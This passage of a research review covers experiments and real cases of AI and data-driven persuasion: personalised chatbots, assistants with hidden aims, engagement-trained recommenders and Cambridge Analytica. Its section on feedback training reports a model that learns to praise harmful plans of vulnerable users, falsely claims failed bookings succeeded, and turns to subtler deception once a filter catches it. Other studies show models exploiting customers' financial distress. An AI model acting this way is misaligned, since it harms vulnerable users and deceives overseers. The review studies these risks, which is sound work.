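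Results also depend on which outcome is measured. Those ratings showed no benefit from personalisation over generic posts, but donations in the same experiment showed one. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. They had models talk to 14,779 people in the UK about real petitions, and counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website and signed with their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05.

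They did not test personalisation, but their result limits what can be concluded from the 0.43-point figure. The figure measures opinions, so a profile's effect on what people do could be larger or smaller. It also provides little evidence about personality, because the profiles contained demographic facts and political attitudes instead of Big Five traits. Matz and her colleagues used personality traits, but mostly measured ratings and stated willingness to pay. A better test would compare a personality-tailored conversation with the best available generic one and record what people do afterwards.

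In the petition experiments, conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore gain more from using profiles to find people who already agree than from using them to word the appeal.

### More information, faster

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people skilled at persuasion, in text conversations with strangers about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

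| Human persuaders | How much further the AI moved opinions |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | +8.2 pp |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | +5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | +5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | +4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | +4.1 pp |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

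When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and response speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. Under these limits, it also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

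This is good evidence that the AI's usual length and speed gave it the advantage, but the researchers changed both at once. They also did not set the number of claims directly, so other features of long, fast replies may have contributed. Still, the result helps explain why profiles added so little in the 2025 experiments. Someone who receives 37 claims has a good chance of getting one that suits them, even if the sender can't predict which. Choosing the right claim in advance matters more when the sender can make only a few.

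Human persuaders who said they had relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people seemed largely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. In the 2025 experiments, asking the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it became less accurate but not clearly more persuasive.

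The debater study also included an experiment with real money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, but in the experiment they had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or facial expressions.

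The effects had faded considerably when the researchers contacted participants from the opinion experiments again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect. All these participants had agreed to take part in a paid study, whereas most people can close a chat window when they lose interest.

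### Chatbots with hidden aims

In these experiments, the model argued for a position that the person could recognise and resist. A chatbot that seems to help the person while serving someone else's interests is closer to what most of the definitions call manipulation.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary decisions about money (such as which fitness tracker to buy) or emotional difficulties (such as how to respond to criticism at work). Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, for example a cheap product with subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked to a GPT-4o assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help. Another secretly tried to steer participants to a particular harmful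 option. A third did the same, but was also given a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
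| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful switches in the money decisions, 35.8% with the helpful assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim, but the effect is large in both sets of figures. The list of tactics added almost nothing to the effect, so a company would not need a psychologist to build such a system. In the money decisions, about 87% of people still found the assistant with a hidden aim helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

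The experiment does not show how much a profile helps a manipulator, because no manipulative assistant worked without one. All three assistants, including the helpful one, had the participant's scores from a short Big Five questionnaire. The two manipulative ones also had instructions to consider weaknesses connected with those traits. People with lower self-esteem were more likely to make harmful switches in the money decisions, which suggests that some people are easier to exploit. But for safety reasons the researchers had excluded anybody with a mental or physical health condition, which left out some of the people who might be most vulnerable. The products were also imaginary, and nobody lost money by following bad advice.

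In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave 2,012 frequent e-book readers a real choice of one book from a large Kindle catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a sponsored book was no more likely than any other to suit the reader.

With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to pick sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. Both chatbot conditions placed the books the same way, so the extra 34 points came from what the chatbot wrote. Results did not differ significantly among the five models tested.

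Only 22% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, that share fell to 15%, but fewer people (40.7%) chose a sponsored book. A company that wanted to avoid detection would therefore lose some sales, though it would still sell far more than with the search page. When the researchers warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. Carrella and colleagues similarly found that a popup did little to weaken matched political advertisements.

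Afterwards, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest in the sponsored books. Most people in every condition valued their choice at less than a dollar, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about more expensive decisions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions.

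### Covert heart-rate and pupil data

Sensors in watches and headsets might let a chatbot detect that its last argument has just made someone tense, which a profile of lasting traits cannot show. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tried this with 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that recorded heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held on a topic such as education or the cost of living. In two of them, the model received the sensor readings and adapted its replies to them. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

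While the sensing was secret, people rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. Over all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). Once participants knew about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no clear sign that the effect on their opinions had shrunk too. The conversations with disclosed sensing always came last, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the ratings.

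The bodily signals may not be what made the chatbot more persuasive. In the sensing conversations, the model received both the readings and instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. It received neither in the other conversations, so the instructions alone could have changed its style. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and a chatbot that asks fewer questions may sound more convincing.

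In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in nearly all replies when the model had both the readings and an instruction to use them, in 15% with the instruction alone and in 3% with the readings alone. The test did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone, nor did it establish that the model had understood the person's emotions. Heart rate and pupil size also change with movement and the brightness of the display. A more informative experiment would give the model the same instructions every time but sometimes give it another person's readings. If the chatbot were just as persuasive with the wrong readings, the advantage would have come from its change of style.

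## How systems trained on user feedback can learn to steer people

In the experiments on persuasive chatbots, somebody had told the model what to persuade people of, but a system can also learn to steer its users without being told to. Suppose a company trains its software by rewarding it for clicks, viewing time or approval. The software can increase its reward by serving people better, but it may also do so by changing them, so that they click more often or approve more easily. Training reinforces either behavior if it raises the reward.

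### A five-round example

A feed might show five videos, one at a time, and earn a point for each click. Videos that suit the user's present taste each have a 0.5 chance of a click, so five of them earn 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 clicks on average. Another kind of video has only a 0.4 chance the first time, but it narrows the user's taste. For example, someone who has watched one angry political video may find calmer ones dull and want more angry ones. If later videos of this kind have a 0.8 chance of a click, five of them earn 0.4 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.6 clicks on average.

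A *short-sighted* (or myopic) system maximises the expected reward from the next round only. It compares 0.5 with 0.4 and shows what the user already likes. A *long-horizon* system maximises the total over many rounds, so it compares 2.5 with 3.6 and narrows the user's taste. Two rounds are enough to reverse the choice, because 0.4 + 0.8 is more than 0.5 + 0.5.

Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor γ (the Greek letter gamma), which lies between 0 and 1:

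total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + γ⁴r₅

Here r₁ is the reward in the first round, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. With the numbers above, narrowing the user's taste yields a higher discounted total whenever γ is more than about 0.25. The system would leave the user's taste unchanged only if a click in the next round counted for about a quarter of a click now, or less.

Making a system short-sighted gives only partial protection. If it shows the angry video once as a trial, the chance of a click on the next one rises to 0.8. A system that detects this increase will keep showing angry videos, even though it never planned the change.

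The same numbers could also result from something good, such as a dull first chess lesson that leads to a lasting hobby, and designers cannot distinguish the two cases by counting clicks. Designers also have good reasons to want a longer horizon. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) points out that recommenders built only around clicks and watch time often reduce users' satisfaction and trust in the long run. But lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait also lets the system gain more reward by changing the user.

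### Recommenders that change their audience

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies this problem in *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries out actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. The paper uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender influencing people's opinions to increase their engagement later. A recommendation shifts a person's opinion, the opinion affects what they click on next, and those clicks are the reward. The software does not need a record of the opinion.

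One test for tampering, which does not require intent, compares the trained system with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions. If the two would ever recommend different things in the same situation, the real system is exploiting its influence over the user.

In a simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender showed each user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only data on a user were how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The simulation also included a simplified version of an effect that other researchers had found on social media, in which a post from the opposing side made users more likely to click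 on posts from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

The recommender learned a strategy with three stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their leaning. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same stages on new users whose preferences had not appeared in training. It had no way to shift the centrist user's preferences, so it showed that user what they liked.

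Giving up some clicks early can lead to more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing posts would get an average of 12 clicks from the strong left user. If seven right-wing posts were enough to reach the 75% limit, the average would rise to 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75, or about 18.

A much simpler recommender, which chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that strategies that don't deliberately polarise users can do about as well. However, about three of those ten random posts would come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident, so the comparison does not fully separate polarising from non-polarising strategies.

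Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could predict how a recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had been offered and what they had chosen, then used it to estimate how tastes would develop under a different recommender. The estimates were close to the tastes that the simulation produced.

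The researchers also measured how much the users' tastes had moved. One measure scores everything a user chose against the user's original tastes. Another scores those choices against the tastes the same user would have developed with a random feed, which stands in for having no recommender. A negative score on either measure means that a user with those tastes would have found the items unwelcome.

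| Recommender | Engagement, by current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system earned the most engagement by drawing users into a narrow range of tastes, where their choices were more predictable. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, but not as far. For the last row, Carroll and colleagues added the two other measures to the system's goal, so that it lost reward when it moved people away from those reference points. They describe the loss of engagement as slight. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system, a drop that a company selling advertising would certainly notice, but only about 8% lower than with the short-sighted one.

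Any such penalty needs a reference point, which is difficult to choose. If the reference point is a person's original tastes, the system will keep under-serving someone who has independently developed an interest in politics. Using a random feed as the reference point allows for some natural change, but hardly anyone would choose to use such a feed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes a budget that limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in a single step. These shifts must still be measured from a baseline, and according to the paper, the right one depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

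### What simulated users can show

Simulations can show that ordinary training methods will find a manipulative strategy if one exists and is rewarded, but not that such a strategy exists outside the simulation, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the users change. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had programmed their simulated users to become more moderate after seeing opposing posts, the same algorithm would have learned to do something else. Carroll and colleagues likewise chose a set-up in which changing people's tastes increased the algorithm's reward. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

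Real feeds are harder to interpret because researchers can see people's clicks but not their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a temporary campaign can permanently change a feed even if the person's tastes stay the same. If a recommender underestimates someone's interest in cookery, it rarely shows them cookery videos and so never collects the clicks that would correct the mistake. A campaign that briefly shows more of these videos lets the system collect those clicks and correct its estimate. A lasting change in someone's feed may therefore mean that the system has detected an existing taste rather than created a new one. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to measure people's preferences separately from what the platform shows them.

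### Chatbots trained on approval

Language models can learn from users' reactions too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on the "love" reactions that people gave its messages. A model predicted these reactions from the text, and its predictions closely tracked the real rate over ten past updates (*r* = 0.95). But on its own it mainly rewarded a positive tone, so the paper recommends combining it with separate checks on accuracy and safety. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) points to the risks of learning from feedback, citing OpenAI's disclosure that year about *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter and agree with users.

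In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a model could learn to single out the people who are easiest to exploit, a more serious failure than flattering everybody. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model to imitate the top-rated sixteenth and avoid the bottom sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated model.

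When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. One user, a pharmacist addicted to the lottery, was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them to fund gambling, and the model called the plan clever. In another setting, a booking tool always failed and users gave poor ratings when told about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through.

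Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy-style conversations exploitable, and the rest gave good ratings for sound advice. Even when just 2% were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating the others properly.

Simple arithmetic helps explain how a model can learn to target exploitable users even when they make up only 2% of all users. Suppose harmful encouragement raises an exploitable user's rating from 5 to 9 but lowers everyone else's from 7 to 2. Giving it to everyone would lower the average rating by 4.82 points (0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 4), while giving it only to the exploitable users would raise the average by 0.08. The training method can magnify this small gain. If the model learned to imitate the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, and those with exploitable users received the highest ratings, they would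 make up about a third of the conversations it imitated.

The model still has to recognise these users. This was easy in the main experiment, because their profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Follow-up tests, in which half the users were exploitable, used different clues. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for exploitable users and blue for the others, the model learned even faster. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on the user's replies during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others. A harmless detail can therefore serve as a marker of vulnerability if the two happen to go together, and profiling mistakes spread the harm to people outside the target group.

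These conversations were only one or two exchanges long, so the model exploited weaknesses users already had rather than gradually reshaping their preferences as in the five-round example. Williams and colleagues call this *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes. They also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the process was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

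### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. But they improved the model's scores on public tests, which made it look safer than it was.

The next safeguard used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions of this filter. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and turned to a subtler tactic, talking people out of booking with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter had removed the tactic it could recognise, but the chatbot was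 still rewarded for hiding the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar risk in training models to be truthful, which can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users in training were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests average over general questions, but the harmful behaviour appeared only with a particular kind of user.

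All these users were simulated, and some of the settings were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. The researchers found the same pattern in a second family of models, but the largest of these was small by current standards. They point to a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which real people judged a model's answers, and training on human approval taught the model to mislead them. That study is evidence for the general mechanism in lower-stakes tasks, but not that models target vulnerable people.

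More recent models can exploit a customer's vulnerability when a company instructs them to promote a particular choice. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an airline customer who mentioned being very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without other instructions, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When it had hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to choose the voucher. Of the 15 models tested, all but GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's choice, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's choice in at most 2.1% of replies.

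The manipulator in this case is the company that wrote the instruction. The case still matters for feedback training because it shows that the models can already use the tactic, so training would only have to reward it. How well the tactic would work on customers is a separate question. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how much it changes what people believe and do. Jiang and colleagues cite research with 10,101 participants in which the frequency of manipulative tactics did not reliably predict their effect.

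### Five days with a chatbot

Evidence from real people over several days is much less dramatic. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third had a description of them based on a long questionnaire about their lives, values and personality.

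People felt closer to the chatbot each day and rated it as more competent and useful, but these changes were about the same for all three versions. Neither kind of personalisation made people more willing to accept impossible suggestions or more likely to regret what they had shared. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. They assigned the personalisation at random but had no group that went without a chatbot, so some of the change over the week could come from growing used to the task or from answering the same questions every day.

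Personalisation made some difference to how people took advice and what they disclosed. After the first session, people who used either personalised version were less inclined to follow its advice than those who used the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may put people off, but that cannot explain the result for the memory version, which had nothing to remember on the first day. They acknowledge that its instructions also differed from those of the ordinary version, which may have been the cause. Willingness to follow advice rose in all three groups. It rose fastest in the questionnaire group, which by the fifth day had closed about half of its initial gap with the ordinary group.

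The number of personal disclosures in people's messages also rose in every group, but about 60% faster with the memory version. People in that group did not report more intimate conversations than the others. If the effect is real, a chatbot that remembers more may lead people to reveal more, which would give it more to remember. The evidence is tentative because the difference in the average number of disclosures, 3.34 against 3.04, narrowly missed statistical significance.

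By the end of the week, people who had used the ordinary or the memory version were less comfortable asking other people for advice. The questionnaire group showed no such drop. The researchers suspect that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this.

These mostly reassuring results are little guide to the effects of feedback training, because the trial's chatbot adapted by reading notes about each person, and nobody trained it to maximise their approval or the time they spent with it. The researchers also told it not to escalate the emotional tone of conversations, after it sometimes did so in a pilot. To test the danger that Williams and colleagues describe, researchers would have to reward a chatbot for real people's reactions over many rounds, which would be hard to justify ethically if they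 expected it to cause harm.

### Changing the style or changing the argument

The DeepMind chatbot had no position to promote, but when a chatbot does, the kind of personalisation can matter a great deal. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The researchers chose companies that a sensible investor could rank in any order. They gave the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to defend, rotating through them regardless of what the participant thought.

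The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently. *Style-based* personalisation matched the chatbot's writing style to the participant's Big Five scores, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis for extraverts. *Context-based* personalisation connected the arguments to facts such as the participant's job, age, income and values. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments stayed the same.

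| Personalisation | Changed their ranking without it | Changed their ranking with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-based | 40.8% | 53.3% | +12.5 pp |
| Context-based | 35.0% | 59.2% | +24.2 pp |

Only the context-based effect remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Using context also moved people's rankings closer to the chatbot's. The effect is larger than the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalisation in political conversations, although the measures are not directly comparable. A small push can more easily change a choice among three similar companies, and a person's income or age is clearly relevant to an investment.

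Details of people's lives could make for better advice, but here the researchers had fixed the recommendation in advance, and the chatbot used those details to support whichever ranking it had been given. The effect on actual investing is less clear. Context-based personalisation made no detectable difference to how likely participants said they were to invest in each company, and they did not have to invest any money.

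People who received the context-based arguments knew that the chatbot had tailored them and said it had influenced them more. Yet their ratings of its trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability and answer quality were not detectably higher. A company that monitored its chatbot only through satisfaction scores would have seen no sign that one version was changing many more people's decisions than the other.

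## Documented attempts to use profiles for covert or political influence

Records of real campaigns are much less complete than those of experiments, in which researchers know what each person saw and did. The companies that ran the campaigns often wrote these records to impress clients. The records usually show what data a company held, but seldom whether its messages changed anyone's mind.

### Cambridge Analytica

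SCL, a British political consultancy, traded mostly as Cambridge Analytica. It became notorious in March 2018, when a former employee, Christopher Wylie, told newspapers how it had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The fullest official account of what it did with the data comes from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) described what its staff had learned from 31 servers, 42 laptops and computers, and more than 300,000 documents.

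The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic whose Facebook app, thisisyourdigitallife, included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it. The app also collected data on their Facebook friends, unless those friends had blocked this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimates that the app collected data on up to 87 million people this way. Like earlier researchers, Kogan could use Likes to estimate the traits of people who had never taken the quiz.

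Kogan's company signed a contract with SCL in June 2014 and eventually supplied data on about 30 million American voters. At least 99% of those voters had personality scores that were estimated rather than based on their own quiz answers. A month before the contract, Facebook had refused Kogan's request for extended access to its data, but it let his app keep running during a grace period for existing apps.

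SCL added the Facebook material to a much larger collection that it had mostly bought. The ICO found evidence of these datasets, among others, as of September 2015.

| Data | Items per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook Likes | 570 | 30 million |
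| Psychographic inventories | 10 | 30 million |

SCL claimed in its marketing material to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults. A person in all five datasets would have had about 4,130 data points, and most people would have had far fewer. The ICO did not have a complete list of the datasets, but it judged that SCL may have exaggerated.

SCL matched Kogan's records to its own by name, date of birth and location. The combined profile could include a voter's address, age, voting frequency, probable party and predicted personality traits. The company then used machine learning to produce further scores, such as how partisan a person was, and to find clusters of similar people to target. Some of this needed no psychology, because the Likes SCL analysed included "Re-elect President Obama in 2012" and "National Rifle Association", which reveal a person's politics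 far more directly than their openness or neuroticism does.

The ICO found that SCL made these predictions mostly with free, widely available software libraries, and found no secret technology behind them. SCL tried different models until it found the most accurate one for each dataset. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some SCL staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company's leaders were telling the public.

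What voters received is much less clear. SCL worked with AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that placed Facebook advertisements for SCL's clients and built a canvassing tool for campaigns. The ICO understood that some of Kogan's data, or predictions made from it, had informed political advertising, and suspected that this included advertising in the 2016 presidential election. But it could not determine which of the data, if any, SCL had used in any specific part of a campaign. It did rule out the common accusation that Kogan's data was used in the Brexit referendum, because the data he gave SCL covered only American voters. SCL's limited work for the Leave.EU campaign involved membership data from the UK Independence Party.

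The ICO investigated how SCL handled personal data and did not measure whether SCL's advertisements changed any votes. Election results don't settle the question either. Ted Cruz lost the 2016 Republican nomination and Donald Trump won the presidency after each hired Cambridge Analytica, but both campaigns did many other things. If the company's trait estimates were about as good as the weaker ones in published research on Likes, they would have put roughly 60% of people on the correct side of the median, which would probably have lost most of the possible gain from tailoring. A large effect from personality matching is therefore unlikely, though the company could have helped its clients in more ordinary ways, such as finding undecided voters.

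*Outside the system* (Byline Times, 2020), by a former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had questioned the ICO, criticised the regulator's letter as too narrow. For example, the letter did not address a Channel 4 News report that Trump's campaign had tried to deter African Americans from voting. This criticism of the letter's scope is fair. Persuading people not to vote differs from changing their opinions, and a campaign could attempt it using only data on race and voting history.

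### Five kinds of gun owner

Evidence from another Cambridge Analytica client does show what the company sent to different psychological groups. In 2025 the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on the company's work for the National Shooting Sports Foundation (NSSF), the gun industry's trade group. The NSSF wanted to help elect Trump in 2016 and preserve the Republican majority in the Senate.

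The trade group gave Cambridge Analytica data on gun owners from warranty cards, hunting licences, magazine subscriptions and voter rolls, along with a sporting goods retailer's customer database. Since the late 1990s, some gun-makers had been handing over customers' details for political use without the customers' knowledge. Cambridge Analytica matched the names and addresses with data brokers' records of purchases, lifestyles and opinions. It then used a psychological assessment tool to sort people into risk-takers, carers, go-getters, individualists and supporters.

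Each group received its own advertisements on Facebook and by post. The company described carers as led by their emotions but reluctant to express them, and thought they would respond to appeals to their altruism. The advertisements for carers showed several generations of a family outdoors and urged readers to "take care of your country". Risk-takers read a warning that the Supreme Court could be "turned into an enemy to your gun rights".

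Cambridge Analytica's internal reports counted nearly 378 million online views of the advertisements, but one person could account for many views. The figure does not show how many people changed their vote, or whether carers responded better to the family pictures than they would have to the warning about the Supreme Court. The list may have been more useful than the psychological profiling, because everyone on it had some connection with guns or outdoor sports, and a single message about gun rights could have suited most of them.

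The NSSF declined to comment on ProPublica's latest stories but had earlier defended its data collection as entirely legal. One gun owner and firearms instructor told ProPublica that he liked the industry's advocacy but was furious to learn that Cambridge Analytica had received his data. He objected to the campaign's method even though he shared its cause, which fits the view that manipulation can wrong people without working against their interests.

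### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

A platform can secretly change what people see without using psychological profiles. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week to test whether emotions spread online. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

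Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of such words. For one group of users, Facebook hid some of their friends' positive posts each time the feed loaded, and for another it hid some of the negative ones. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts chosen at random. It assigned people to groups by their user ID numbers and didn't need any information about their personalities.

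The researchers then counted emotional words in what the users themselves wrote that week. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. When Facebook hid negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points. The effects were at most 0.02 standard deviations, but the researchers argued that even a tiny effect adds up across so many users.

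Word counts are also a crude measure of mood. People who see gloomy posts may write less cheerfully out of tact, and a word count can register "not happy" as positive because it contains "happy". The experiment is therefore better evidence that Facebook could covertly influence what people wrote than that it made them sadder. Facebook relied on its general terms of use instead of asking for consent, and the journal later published a statement of concern about this. Because Facebook could randomly assign hundreds of thousands of people to different conditions, it detected an effect that nobody outside the company would have noticed.

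### The Reddit experiment

More than a decade later, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI-written arguments on people who did not know they were in a study. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters already awarded a "delta" to replies that changed their minds, so the researchers could use deltas to measure persuasion.

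Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. In the generic condition, the model was given only the post it was answering. In the personalised condition, it could also use the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had inferred from their Reddit history. A third condition used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, which the forum's users award to comments that change their view.

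The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, gave these success rates.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | about 3% |

The inferred profile added only about one percentage point to the generic version, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between the AI and ordinary users is far larger, but the researchers did not assign human commenters to posts at random, so this comparison is less reliable than one between the AI conditions. Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters judged arguments of the same kind, and GPT-4o placed at about the 78th percentile.

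Part of the AI's success may have come from using false identities. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An invented experience can be persuasive because readers have no way to check it and may feel rude doubting it. The experiment did not isolate this effect or test whether people still held their new opinions a week later.

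The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them after it had ended. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission. They complained to the university in 2025 and asked it to prevent publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched from values-based arguments, which the ethics commission had reviewed, to personalised ones without consulting the commission again. The instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

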